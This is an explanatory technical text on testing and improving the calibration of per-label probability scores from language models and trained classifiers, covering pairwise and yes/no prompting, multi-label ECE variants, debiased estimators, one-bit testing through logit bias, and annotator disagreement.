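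Another option is to ask the model which of two labels better describes the text, for every pair of labels, with "none" included as a label. Ma and colleagues combine the answers with the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies some rating systems for chess players. It gives each label a strength $s$ such that the probability of label $i$ beating label $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

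A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the comparisons. Each label's score is the sigmoid of the difference between its strength and that of "none". When anger and sadness are evenly matched with each other, both score 0.9 if each beats "none" with a probability of 0.9, and both score 0.1 if that probability is 0.1. The method can therefore distinguish a text where both labels apply from one where neither does.

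Asking separate questions takes more compute as the number of labels grows. Seven emotions require 7 yes/no questions or 28 pairwise ones for each text, and 27 emotions require 27 or 378. One of the datasets that Henning and colleagues used has 8,930 medical codes, so pairwise comparison would take about 40 million questions for each hospital note.

### Comparison with human annotators

Ma and colleagues tested these scores against the share of annotators who chose each label. If two of three annotators chose anger, for example, the target for anger is 0.67. They used 200 texts from GoEmotions and 200 from MFRC, the Reddit posts about morality.

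One of their measures is the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between score and target over all labels:

$$L_1 = \sum_{c} |s_c - h_c|$$

Here $s_c$ is the score of label $c$, and $h_c$ is the share of annotators who chose it. With seven emotions, the distance can range from 0 to 7.

The other measure is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which heavily penalises confident errors. The paper's formula multiplies only the probabilities of the labels that apply and takes the negative logarithm of the product. A method that gave every label a score of 1 would therefore get a perfect NLL. But according to an appendix, each text provides information on every label, including those that don't apply.

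The results also suggest that the NLL calculation counts absent labels. Comparison with "none" had an L1 distance of 4.71 on GoEmotions. Scores that were too low could explain this only if annotators had chosen nearly five of the seven emotions for a typical text, so many of the scores must have been far too high. High scores would have lowered the NLL under the published formula, but the method's NLL was a very poor 23.93. The calculation was therefore probably closer to the usual version for multi-label tasks, which adds up the log loss of every label, whether or not it applies.

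The table shows results for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, followed by three methods trained on labelled texts. F1 is computed for each text. "Written labels only" gives a score of almost 1 to each label the model wrote and almost 0 to the rest.

| Method | GoEmotions L1 | GoEmotions NLL | GoEmotions F1 | MFRC L1 | MFRC NLL | MFRC F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
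| Comparison with "none" | 4.71 | 23.93 | 0.27 | 1.85 | 5.34 | 0.51 |
| Written labels only | 1.31 | 24.11 | 0.39 | 1.07 | 19.70 | 0.59 |
| Yes/no questions | 1.32 | 3.60 | 0.43 | 1.27 | 2.49 | 0.51 |
| Pairwise questions | 2.64 | 7.62 | 0.41 | 2.11 | 3.55 | 0.41 |
| Maximum over steps | 1.27 | 4.04 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 2.32 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuned Llama, maximum over steps | 0.72 | 4.15 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 4.87 | 0.73 |
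| Linear probes | 0.71 | 2.42 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 2.81 | 0.81 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.63 | 2.72 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 3.00 | 0.82 |

On GoEmotions, the maximum over steps has an L1 distance of 1.27, close to the 1.31 for the written labels. This fits the finding that the top label usually takes nearly all of the probability at each step, which puts its maximum close to 1. The maximum has a far lower NLL, but the NLL of the written labels depends on how close to 0 and 1 the researchers set the scores. If a label the model did not write turns out to apply, it adds 6.9 to the NLL when its score is 0.001 and 11.5 when its score is 0.00001.

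L1 is a poor test of whether scores are good probabilities because rounding a calibrated score to 0 or 1 can reduce the L1 distance. Suppose all annotators choose a label for 30% of a group of similar texts and none choose it for the rest. A score of 0.3 for every text is calibrated and has an average distance of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, while a score of 0 for every text has an average distance of only 0.30. The NLL does not have this flaw, because log loss is a proper scoring rule.

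By either measure, the methods that need no training did not do well on GoEmotions. Ma and colleagues warn that a constant score such as 0.1 for every label often has a very good L1 and NLL when most labels are absent. If an average of one of the seven emotions applied to each text, a constant 0.1 would have an L1 distance of 1.5 and an NLL of about 2.9, and a constant 0 would have an L1 distance of 1.0. Every untrained method had a higher NLL than the constant 0.1 (at least 3.60) and a higher L1 distance than the constant 0 (at least 1.27). The average of one emotion is assumed, but it is plausible because the test set was balanced between texts with no label, one label and several labels. A constant score can't identify which labels apply and would do very badly on F1.

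Yes/no questions also need a capable model. With the 8B Llama model, their scores on MFRC had an L1 distance of 3.03 from the annotators. Scoring each of the six moral foundations 0.5 would give a distance of at most 3.0. The maximum over steps did better with this model, with a distance of 1.58.

Ma and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 2 70B with the chat version, which had further training. The chat version had a worse NLL for the maximum over steps and for comparison with "none", but the two versions were similar for yes/no and pairwise questions.

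The trained methods had much lower L1 distances and higher F1. BERT, a far smaller network than Llama, had the best L1 and F1 on both datasets, but the linear probes had a slightly better NLL. The probes were trained here to predict the correct labels instead of the ones the model would write. Both BERT and the probes were trained on annotators' labels, whereas the prompted model was given only ten examples.

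### Several yes/no answers in one output

A compromise between a list and separate prompts is a form with a field for every label, such as "care: 1, fairness: 0, loyalty: 0". Each label has its own position, so it gets a score whether or not it applies. *MoVa* uses this format and scores each label by the rescaled probability of "1".

The fields are still not independent, because the model sees its earlier answers when it fills in the next one. *MoVa* compares this to a classifier chain, a method from before language models in which each classifier receives the text and the predictions for all earlier labels:

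$$\hat{y}_k = h_k(x, \hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_{k-1})$$

Here $h_k$ is the classifier for label $k$, and $\hat{y}_k$ is its prediction.

In the anger and disgust example, a perfect model gives disgust a probability of 0.9 after "anger: 1" and 0.1 after "anger: 0". The calibrated score for disgust is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, but a single output contains only one of the two conditional values. If the probability of anger is close to 0.5, a small change in the text can flip the anger label and move the score for disgust from 0.1 to 0.9.

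Averaging over all possible earlier answers would fix this, but their number doubles with each field, so the fifth of five labels has 16 combinations before it. Running the prompt once for each label, with that label's field first, takes less compute. The model then answers for that label before generating any other answer, and the compute required is the same as for separate questions.

A model can classify more accurately when its prompt includes the other labels. On Reddit posts, GPT-4o-mini's F1 for authority was 0.21 with a separate prompt for each moral foundation and 0.43 when it classified all five together. For sanctity, F1 rose from 0.14 to 0.38. To find out why, *MoVa* tested separate prompts that included the joint prompt's answers for the other four foundations. Adding these answers raised F1 by between 0.09 and 0.29, about as much as asking for all the labels together.

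The experiment suggests that related labels help the model, although simply naming the other options may also clarify what each label means. A developer who wants calibrated scores therefore faces a trade-off, because answers to other labels can make a prediction more accurate but also make its probability conditional on answers that may be wrong. *MoVa* compares the prompts by F1, so its results do not show which format gives better-calibrated probabilities.

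### Classifiers with one output for each label

With enough labelled texts, a developer can replace the language model's output layer with one that gives each label its own logit and sigmoid. The usual training loss, binary cross-entropy, adds up the log loss for each label, so the expected loss is lowest when each score equals how often its label applies.

This holds only for the unweighted loss. Rare labels are easy to miss, so developers often give more weight to cases where a label applies. If such cases count $w$ times as much and the true frequency is $q$, the best score becomes

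$$s = \frac{wq}{wq + 1 - q}$$

With double weight, a label that applies to 10% of similar texts should score 18%. Henning and colleagues found that weighting made their classifiers' scores less well calibrated, even where it improved F1.

Agarwal and colleagues compared such classifiers with models trained to write the labels, using reports that had an average of about nine labels each from a set of 1,154. Llama 3.1 8B with a classification layer had the highest macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, at 0.54. Models of similar size trained to write the labels did worse, and only one with 70 billion parameters got similar results. The best model that relied on ten examples in its prompt had 235 billion parameters and reached 0.44. However, uncertainty scores from models trained to write the labels were the most reliable for identifying which reports a human should check. Each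 of these scores covered a whole output, so the test doesn't show which method gives better scores for individual labels.

Trained classifiers are also much faster. Henning and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B assign topics to news stories, which took about 5 seconds per story, or 29 seconds when the prompt included similar stories with their labels. HiDEC, a specialised classifier with 128 million parameters, took about 3 milliseconds per story on the same hardware. Training it took about two and a half hours and used about 20,000 labelled stories. The main drawback of a fixed output layer is that adding a label requires further training on new data, whereas a prompt needs only another line.

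A small trained layer can also read the labels from the prompt. In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) adapted a 4-billion-parameter medical model this way, following the design of Jev. For a chest X-ray, the prompt contains a yes/no question for each of up to 14 findings, and an added layer scores "Yes" and "No" for all of them in a single pass. For comparison, they trained the same model to write the findings as a list.

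The written list gave no probabilities for individual findings, and asking the model to add its confidence to the answer failed. The list-writing model was therefore asked a separate yes/no question about every finding. The expected calibration error of its answers was 0.30, compared with 0.01 for the model with the added layer.

The size of this gap is weak evidence about lists themselves, because the separate yes/no questions were an unfamiliar task for the list-writing model. It had been trained on 10,000 X-rays, each with a list as the answer, while the other model had learned from nearly 140,000 yes/no answers about the same images. The two models identified findings about equally well when each was used as intended, with F1 scores of 0.545 for the list and 0.562 for the added layer, but the list-writing model answered only 52% of the yes/no questions correctly, compared with 94% for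 the other model. Its poor calibration on those questions may not reflect how certain it was when it wrote a list.

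## How is the calibration of per-label scores tested?

Testing the scores for a label such as Sports requires headlines that have known labels and were not used to write the prompt, train the classifier or choose a threshold. Each headline also needs a score for every label, including those the model did not write. Otherwise, the test will miss labels the model wrongly left out.

The table shows invented results for the Sports label on 1,000 headlines, sorted into five bins. If the scores were calibrated, the share in each bin would fall within the range in the last column about 95% of the time.

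| Score | Headlines | Mean score | Share about sport | Range expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 800 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02–0.04 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.18–0.42 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35–0.65 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 40 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.55–0.83 |
| 0.8–1 | 60 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.88–1.00 |

A reliability diagram plots the share of headlines in each bin that have the label against the bin's mean score. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal, and overconfident ones fall below it, as the two highest bins do here. The ECE is only 0.030 because 800 of the 1,000 headlines are in the lowest bin, where the gap between share and score is 0.01. A user who relies on the high scores would see gaps of 0.15 to 0.20.

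### Top answer, single label or whole set

Many studies test only the label with the highest score. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, imagine a medical system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer. Testing only the top label would ignore the 10%, which may matter more to the doctor. They therefore also measure the error for each class separately and combine the results.

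One can instead test the probability of the whole label set. Of the sets that a model gives a probability of 0.6, 60% should be exactly right. This test is useful for deciding whether to accept an output without checking it, but it counts a set with one wrong label the same as a set with ten.

The test also fails when there are many labels. The usual way to compute a set's probability from separate scores is to multiply the probabilities of the decisions to include or exclude each label. Henning and colleagues imagine a classifier that gives the correct decision a probability of 0.99 for each of 8,930 medical codes. The correct set then has a probability of 0.99^8930, or about 10⁻³⁹. Every set has a score close to zero, so there is no range of scores to compare with frequencies. With so many labels, there are also hardly any correct sets to count. The classifiers Henning and colleagues tested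 got the whole set right for at most 65% of news stories, which had 103 possible topics, and for only about 0.2% of hospital notes.

Testing each label separately can also miss miscalibration. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a three-class classifier that passes both the top-answer test and the test of each class. When it gives the first class a probability of 0.1, that class's true frequency is either 0.2 or 0, depending on how the classifier divides the remaining probability between the other two classes. The two cases average 0.1, as calibration requires, but someone who looked at all three scores could make a better forecast.

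### Errors that averaging hides

Researchers sometimes put the scores of all labels into the same bins, which lets the errors of different labels cancel. Suppose a model gives labels A and B a score of 0.8 on each of 100 texts, and A applies to 60 of the texts and B to all 100. The labels apply in 160 of 200 cases, or 80%, so the pooled error is zero even though A's scores are 0.2 too high and B's are 0.2 too low. A user who needs one medical code could therefore trust a badly calibrated score because the system looks reliable overall. Henning and colleagues point out that earlier work on multi-label calibration in computer vision pooled labels this way.

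Errors can also cancel within one label's bin. Kumar and colleagues proved that, for any choice of bins, a model can have a binned error of zero while its true error is at least 0.49. This happens when the true frequency is far above the score in half of each bin and far below it in the other half. Real models are unlikely to be that erratic, but some of their errors do cancel. For an image classifier whose scores Kumar and colleagues had already recalibrated, the error measured with 15 bins was about 0.02, and finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as large.

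When a label is rare, the many easy negative cases hide errors in the few high scores, as in the Sports example. *Labels in Extremes* (2024), a study of classifiers for very large label sets, avoids this by testing only the *k* most confident labels for each text. Choosing *k* is difficult. Hospital notes in Henning and colleagues' data have about 16 codes on average, with a standard deviation of 8, so a small *k* leaves out many relevant codes, while a large *k* includes the easy negatives again.

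### Errors that chance creates

Using more bins reduces cancellation within bins but leaves fewer cases in each. If a bin has 25 cases that all score 0.8 and the scores are perfectly calibrated, the label applies to 20 of them on average, but often to 18 or 23. The observed share differs from 0.8 by about 0.06 on average, and these gaps do not cancel across bins because ECE uses their absolute values. Even if the Sports scores in the table were perfectly calibrated, their ECE on 1,000 headlines would average about 0.013.

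In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues measured this effect by simulating models whose true calibration error they knew. Expected calibration error (ECE) with 15 bins of equal width overstated the error most when the model was perfectly calibrated. Bins with equal numbers of cases gave better estimates. The best number of bins grew with the amount of data because two biases oppose each other. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) calls them binning bias and statistical bias. Plaud and colleagues balance them by increasing the number of bins with the cube root of the number of cases.

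A debiased estimator, which comes from weather forecasting, subtracts the part of the squared gap that chance would produce on its own:

$$\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\left[(\bar{y}_m - \bar{s}_m)^2 - \frac{\bar{y}_m(1-\bar{y}_m)}{n_m - 1}\right]$$

Here $\bar{y}_m$ is the share of cases in bin $m$ to which the label applies, $\bar{s}_m$ is their mean score, and $n_m$ is the number of cases in the bin. If the label applies to 18 of the 25 cases scored 0.8, the squared gap is 0.08², or 0.0064, and the correction is 0.72 × 0.28 / 24, or 0.0084. Subtracting the correction gives −0.002, so there is no evidence of miscalibration in this bin. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of cases required grows with the square root of the number of bins for this estimator, but in proportion to the number of bins for the standard one.

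Other estimators don't use bins. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) sort the cases by score and multiply each case's residual, the outcome (1 or 0) minus the score, by the next case's residual. With calibrated scores, the residuals are independent and average zero, so the products also average zero. If every score is 0.2 too high, the products average 0.2², or 0.04. Their measure, rankECE, is on average never higher than the true squared calibration error.

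*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration error as how much the best possible remapping of the scores would lower the loss. In the earlier example with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, replacing 0.9 with 0.8 lowers the Brier score by 0.005, which is the average squared gap. V-ECE fits a remapping on part of the data and measures the improvement on the rest. Its choice of loss functions also lets it estimate the more familiar absolute gap. A fitted remapping can't beat the best possible one, so the estimate is too low on average. A clearly positive V-ECE is therefore better evidence of miscalibration than an equally large ECE. The method can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

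No estimator is accurate in every case. The label might always apply at a score of 0.801 and never at 0.802, and a finite sample with hardly any repeated scores could not reveal this. Chatterjee and Barber give a formal version of this limit, in which the worst-case bias does not shrink with more data. *T-Cal* (2022) develops a test for miscalibration and likewise finds that detection is possible only if the true frequency changes smoothly with the score. This assumption is usually reasonable, but the data can't confirm it.

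### Significance tests and proper scores

ECE gives the size of an error but does not indicate whether chance could explain it, as *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) points out. Vaicenavicius and colleagues propose a simple test called consistency resampling:

1. Assume that the scores are exactly right, and draw an artificial outcome for each case. A headline scored 0.8 for Sports gets the label with probability 0.8.
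2. Compute the ECE of the real scores against these artificial outcomes.
3. Repeat this many times and count how often the artificial ECE is at least as large as the real one. That fraction is the p-value.

The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, an older alternative described by Silva Filho and colleagues, compares the observed and expected numbers of positive cases in each bin. For the Sports table, its statistic is about 40, whereas it would rarely exceed 11 if the scores were calibrated. The highest bin contributes 28 of this, because its scores predict 57 headlines about sport and it contains only 48.

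*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that these tests will always reject perfect calibration if the sample is large enough, because no real classifier is exactly calibrated. With few cases, they may miss even a serious error. Testing many labels also produces false alarms, about five if 103 perfectly calibrated labels are each tested at the 5% level.

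A confidence interval for the calibration error is often more useful than a pass-or-fail result. Kumar and colleagues obtained intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the test data with replacement and recomputing the error each time. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives one from the debiased estimator instead. In multi-label data, it makes sense to resample whole documents, because the labels of one document are not independent.

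The Brier score and log loss need no bins, and unlike ECE they do not favour a forecaster who always states the base rate. For the Sports table, that forecaster would give every headline 0.133 and have a Brier score of 0.115, worse than the roughly 0.075 for the overconfident scores. Vaicenavicius and colleagues object to using such scores as the only test, because a perfectly calibrated model can still have a poor Brier score. Reporting the calibration error as well answers this objection.

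### A test designed for many labels

Henning and colleagues designed a binning scheme for labels that rarely apply. When they tested a BERT classifier on a development set of 2,315 news stories, most fixed-width bins contained too few stories: 73% of the non-empty bins had ten or fewer, and the median bin had three. When the bins had equal numbers of stories, most contained only scores close to zero and a single wide bin held all the confident predictions, so a rare label looked well calibrated simply because it was rare.

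Their scheme treats each label separately and divides the texts into those for which the label scores at least 0.5 and those for which it scores less. Each group then gets up to five bins of roughly equal size, with at least five texts per bin. If a label has fewer than ten scores on one side of 0.5, each side gets a single bin, and if no text scores 0.5 or more, all ten bins go to the low scores. The multi-label ECE averages the gaps over bins and then over labels:

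$$e_c = \frac{1}{M_c}\sum_m \bigl|\,\text{share}(B_{cm}) - \bar{p}(B_{cm})\,\bigr|, \qquad \text{ECE}_{\text{ML}} = \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_C}{C}$$

Here $e_c$ is the error for label $c$, $C$ is the number of labels, $M_c$ is the number of bins for label $c$, $\text{share}(B_{cm})$ is the proportion of texts in bin $B_{cm}$ that have the label, and $\bar{p}(B_{cm})$ is the mean score of all texts in that bin. The formula weights all of a label's bins equally, whereas ordinary ECE weights them by size, so a few bad positive predictions still raise the error noticeably when there are thousands of easy negatives. Weighting the five bins in the Sports table equally would raise its error from 0.030 to 0.092.

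Small bins add a lot of noise. In a calibrated bin of five cases scored 0.8, the gap between the score and the share of correct labels averages 0.13 by chance. Still, Henning and colleagues tried nine combinations of bin number and minimum bin size, and the ranking of the classifiers did not change.

The experiment used the metric to compare two prompted language models with trained classifiers on 5,000 test stories from RCV1, a collection of news stories with 103 topics. A label's token score was the probability of its first token in the list the model wrote. For verbalised confidence, the model received a separate prompt about each label it had written and answered with a number between 0 and 1. In the versions with examples, the prompt included up to 30 similar training stories with their topics. Errors are in percentage points, and rare labels are those with fewer than 100 training stories.

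| System and score | All labels | Frequent labels | Rare labels | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no examples, token | 22.0 | 14.4 | 29.3 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no examples, verbalised | 19.7 | 13.7 | 24.2 | 46.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, no examples, token | 24.7 | 16.6 | 32.0 | 39.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, no examples, verbalised | 28.3 | 18.3 | 34.4 | 38.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, examples, token | 8.0 | 4.7 | 9.8 | 62.5 |
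| Llama 3.3 70B, examples, verbalised | 8.5 | 4.5 | 10.9 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, examples, token | 8.2 | 4.7 | 10.8 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, examples, verbalised | 9.8 | 4.2 | 12.5 | 62.8 |
| BERT, ordinary loss | 7.9 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 66.4 |
| BERT, focal loss | 6.7 | 3.4 | 8.1 | 67.1 |

Without examples, the token scores were badly calibrated. Retrieved examples cut the calibration error by about two thirds and raised F1 by about 20 points. Much of the improvement in calibration may come from better answers, because a confident score is less wrong when the label is more often right. On the development set, Llama's precision averaged over labels was about 40% without examples and 74% with them.

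Focal loss, which gives less weight in training to cases a classifier already gets confidently right, produced the best result. Henning and colleagues conclude that trained classifiers are consistently better calibrated than language models. Their results support this for classifiers trained with focal loss, but with the ordinary loss BERT scored 7.9, about the same as Llama with examples at 8.0. HiDEC, the specialised classifier, scored 9.0 with its standard loss, worse than either language model's token scores with examples.

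The formula needs a score for every label and story, but labels the model did not write have no token score. Henning and colleagues do not specify what value they used for these labels. It was most likely zero, as in the medical-device benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues. If so, the gap in the low-score bins mostly reflects how often the model missed the label. For example, if a label was missing from the output for 100 stories but correct for two of them, the gap there would be 0.02, whether the model came close to writing the label or gave it almost no probability.

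The errors above 20 points must then come mainly from labels the model did write. If a label's low-score bins had an average gap of 2 points, an overall error of 22 would require an average gap of 42 points in an equal number of high-score bins. The output format may have contributed, because the prompt asked for a bracketed list and the label tokens leave out any uncertainty that the punctuation carries. The study is therefore good evidence against reading these particular numbers as label confidence, but it does not test marginal probabilities or separate yes/no questions.

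A low average can also mislead when most labels are rare. On the hospital notes, BiomedBERT, a trained classifier, had a multi-label ECE of only 3.8 points, but its error was 14.4 points for frequent codes and 16.3 for moderately frequent ones. The average was low because 7,909 of the 8,930 codes were rare, with an error of 2.2 points, and the classifier never predicted many of them. Anyone who uses such a metric should check the error for each frequency group, or for the labels they need.

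### Testing when the probabilities are hidden

Some commercial models return only text. Plaud and colleagues show how to test the calibration of these models with one call per case, if the interface lets users add a constant to a token's logit, a setting usually called "logit bias".

Suppose the model answers A if a statement is true and B if it is false. Subtracting 1.386 from A's logit tests whether the probability of A is at least 0.8, because 0.8 to 0.2 is odds of 4 to 1, and 1.386 is the natural logarithm of 4. If the model always writes the more probable letter, it will now write A only if A's original probability was at least 0.8. Each call therefore shows only whether the probability reaches the threshold.

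Enough calls with different thresholds would reveal the exact probability of each statement, but the test does not need it. It assigns each statement to one threshold and compares the groups. Suppose one group has the threshold 0.8, and 40% of its statements reach it, including 30% that reach it and are true. In another group with the threshold 0.9, 25% reach it, including 20% that are true. If the groups are random samples, about 15% of all statements score between 0.8 and 0.9, and about 10% score in that range and are true. So roughly two thirds of the statements in the bin are true, although the middle of the bin is 0.85. The bin's contribution to the calibration error is

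$$0.10 - 0.85 \times 0.15 = -0.0275,$$

where the minus sign indicates overconfidence. Adding up the absolute values for all bins gives the estimated error.

The Brier score can also be estimated from a single bit per statement, which records whether the statement's score is at least a threshold $t$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. The penalty is $2(1-t)$ if the statement is true and its score is below $t$, $2t$ if the statement is false and its score is at least $t$, and zero otherwise. A true statement with a score of 0.8 has an average penalty of 0.04, which equals its Brier score of (1 − 0.8)².

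This method needs more data. According to the theoretical bounds, reducing the mean squared error of the ECE estimate to a tenth takes about 30 times as many cases when the probabilities are visible and about 300 times as many with one-bit answers. Plaud and colleagues found similar rates in simulations. They also tested four open models on yes/no and multiple-choice questions, hiding the probabilities and using them only for comparison. With one call per question, the one-bit estimate was much closer to the ordinary ECE than an estimate from verbalised confidence. Recovering the probabilities through repeated calls required four to five calls per question to match the one-bit estimate's accuracy.

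The method requires two possible answers, so it works when the model answers a separate yes/no question for each label, but not when it writes a list of labels. Some interfaces also don't offer the logit setting.

### When people disagree about the label

All of these tests compare scores with a reference answer. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue that this makes ECE misleading when the reference is a majority vote. Suppose 60% of people would call each of 100 messages sad and 40% would call it angry. A model that gives "sad" a probability of 0.6 matches the split in opinion exactly. But the majority label is "sad" every time, so the model's top answer is always counted as correct, and its ECE is 0.4. To reach an ECE of zero, it would have to give "sad" a probability of 1, even though 40% of people would choose "angry".

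The problem appeared in a test on about 1,500 pairs of sentences, each with 100 human votes on whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The pairs came from a set chosen for disagreement. An "oracle" that reported the vote shares had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a trained classifier.

Their alternative compares the model with the annotators' shares for each text. The main measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

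$$\text{DistCE}(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c \bigl|f_c(x) - \pi_c(x)\bigr|$$

Here $f_c(x)$ is the model's probability for class $c$ and $\pi_c(x)$ is the share of annotators who chose it. Another measure compares how spread out the model's probabilities and the annotators' choices are across the classes, and a third checks whether both rank the classes in the same order.

The conclusion depends on the measure. Dividing RoBERTa's logits by a constant reduced its ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance from the annotators' shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The adjustment left fewer texts with very large errors, but also fewer on which the model matched people almost exactly. Ilia and Aziz found a similar conflict when they compared language models with people who guessed the next word of a passage. Judged against the majority's word, GPT-2 had a lower ECE (0.20) than a sample of human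 answers (0.57), although the human sample was much closer to the full range of answers.

The flaw is more in the majority vote than in ECE itself. If the reference for each message were the answer of one randomly chosen annotator, "sad" would be correct 60% of the time and the oracle's ECE would be zero apart from sampling noise. This test needs only one label per text, but the dataset must keep individual answers. It can't show whether the model's probabilities reflect which texts annotators disagree on, because a model that gave every text the dataset's average label shares would also pass. Comparing the model's probabilities with the annotators' shares for each text can show this.

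Comparing a model's scores with annotators' vote shares requires many annotators per text. The distance Baan and colleagues use is a proper scoring rule, as they describe it, only if the vote shares match the true shares. With one vote per text, rounding a calibrated score to 0 or 1 can reduce this distance, as it can the L1 distance. The problem is negligible with 100 votes per text, but not with the handful that many datasets have.

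For a multi-label task, researchers can compare each label's score with the share of annotators who chose it, as Ma and colleagues did. The right reference depends on how the score will be used. An editor who wants to predict the archive's official labels needs scores calibrated against those labels, while someone studying how readers perceive a message needs scores calibrated against the annotator shares. Henning and colleagues acknowledge that their metric measures calibration only against the reference labels, and they know of no repeated annotations for the news stories or hospital notes.

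## Are the probabilities calibrated when only one answer can be right?

Requiring the probabilities to sum to one is appropriate when exactly one label is correct. Base models that answer directly are often well calibrated on such tasks, but instruction-tuned models are usually overconfident. After a model has reasoned at length, the probability of its final answer token is a poor indicator of whether the answer is right.

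### Why next-token training could produce calibration

In theory, a base model minimises its expected log loss by matching the true frequencies for every input. No real model does this, but calibration requires much less. If a model is right on 60% of the questions it answers with 0.7 confidence, it can lower its loss by reducing that confidence to 0.6 on all of them, without learning anything new about the questions.

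Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's confidence in its top answer is perfectly calibrated if and only if no rule for adjusting that confidence, such as changing every 0.7 to 0.6, can lower the loss. They then assume that training finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn. This is plausible, but they have only partial proofs of it.

### Early evidence from multiple-choice questions

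Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. The prompts listed the possible answers with letters, and the researchers took each letter's probability as the model's confidence in that answer. On the multiple-choice tasks of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, the largest models were well calibrated. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt, but models were not noticeably better calibrated on tasks where they were more accurate.

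Replacing one of the options with "none of the above" significantly reduced both accuracy and calibration. Developers who add "neither" or "other" so that a list of labels covers every case may therefore get a proper single-label task but less well calibrated probabilities.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model before and after post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, and post-training made the match considerably worse. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI used, so post-training can make a model's probabilities less calibrated without making its answers much less accurate.

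Some early assistants were still much better calibrated than others. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right 55% of the time.

### Grouping answers by meaning

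To extend calibration to answers in words, Nakkiran and colleagues draw 50 answers to each question from the model at its original probabilities and group them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. They take the largest group's share of the 50 answers as the model's confidence, and count the model as right if that group matches the reference answer.

It is less obvious that next-token training should calibrate these groups, because the model has to adjust them one token at a time. Suppose a model answers a question about a capital city with "Paris" 30% of the time, "Rome" 20% of the time, and a sentence beginning with "It" 50% of the time. Four fifths of those sentences name Paris and the rest name Rome, so Paris has a total probability of 0.7. If the model is right on only 60% of such questions, its loss would fall if the total for Paris fell to 0.6. The first-token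 probabilities would have to change as follows:

| First token | Before | After | Share that goes on to name Paris, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.300 | 0.257 | 100% |
| It | 0.500 | 0.476 | 80% |
| Rome | 0.200 | 0.267 | 0% |

The right value for "It" depends on how many of the sentences will name Paris. To make the adjustment, the network must be able to predict, before it writes anything, how often it will answer Paris rather than Rome, but it doesn't need to predict which answer is correct.

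Nakkiran and colleagues derive three predictions from this. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Post-training can break the calibration, because much of it does not minimise log loss. Reasoning before answering can also break it, because on a hard problem the model cannot predict which answer its reasoning will reach.

They tested the predictions in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of the datasets contained mathematics problems and two contained factual questions, and every prompt included five worked examples.

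| Model and style of answer | Result |
|---|---|
| Base model, a word or a sentence | Well calibrated in nearly all tests |
| Post-trained model, a word or a sentence | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Base model, reasoning first | Underconfident on mathematics |
| Post-trained model, reasoning first | Underconfident on school mathematics, overconfident on competition problems |

Even base models with less than a billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered directly, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, found that calibration improved with model size when the options were lettered.

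Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B to see which part of post-training harms calibration. The first was the base model. The second had also been trained to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning, which uses log loss. The third had then gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Only the third was badly miscalibrated. This result supports the theory, but it covers a single family of models.

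The underconfidence after reasoning comes from how the test measures confidence. If 60% of a base model's attempts at each problem reach the right answer and the other 40% are spread over many wrong ones, the most common answer is right every time, but the test assigns it a confidence of only 0.6. When the same models had to answer the mathematics problems immediately, they made more mistakes but were calibrated.

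To test the proposed cause more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues also trained a small add-on to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's own final answers. The more accurate these predictions were for a given model and style of answer, the better the calibration was.

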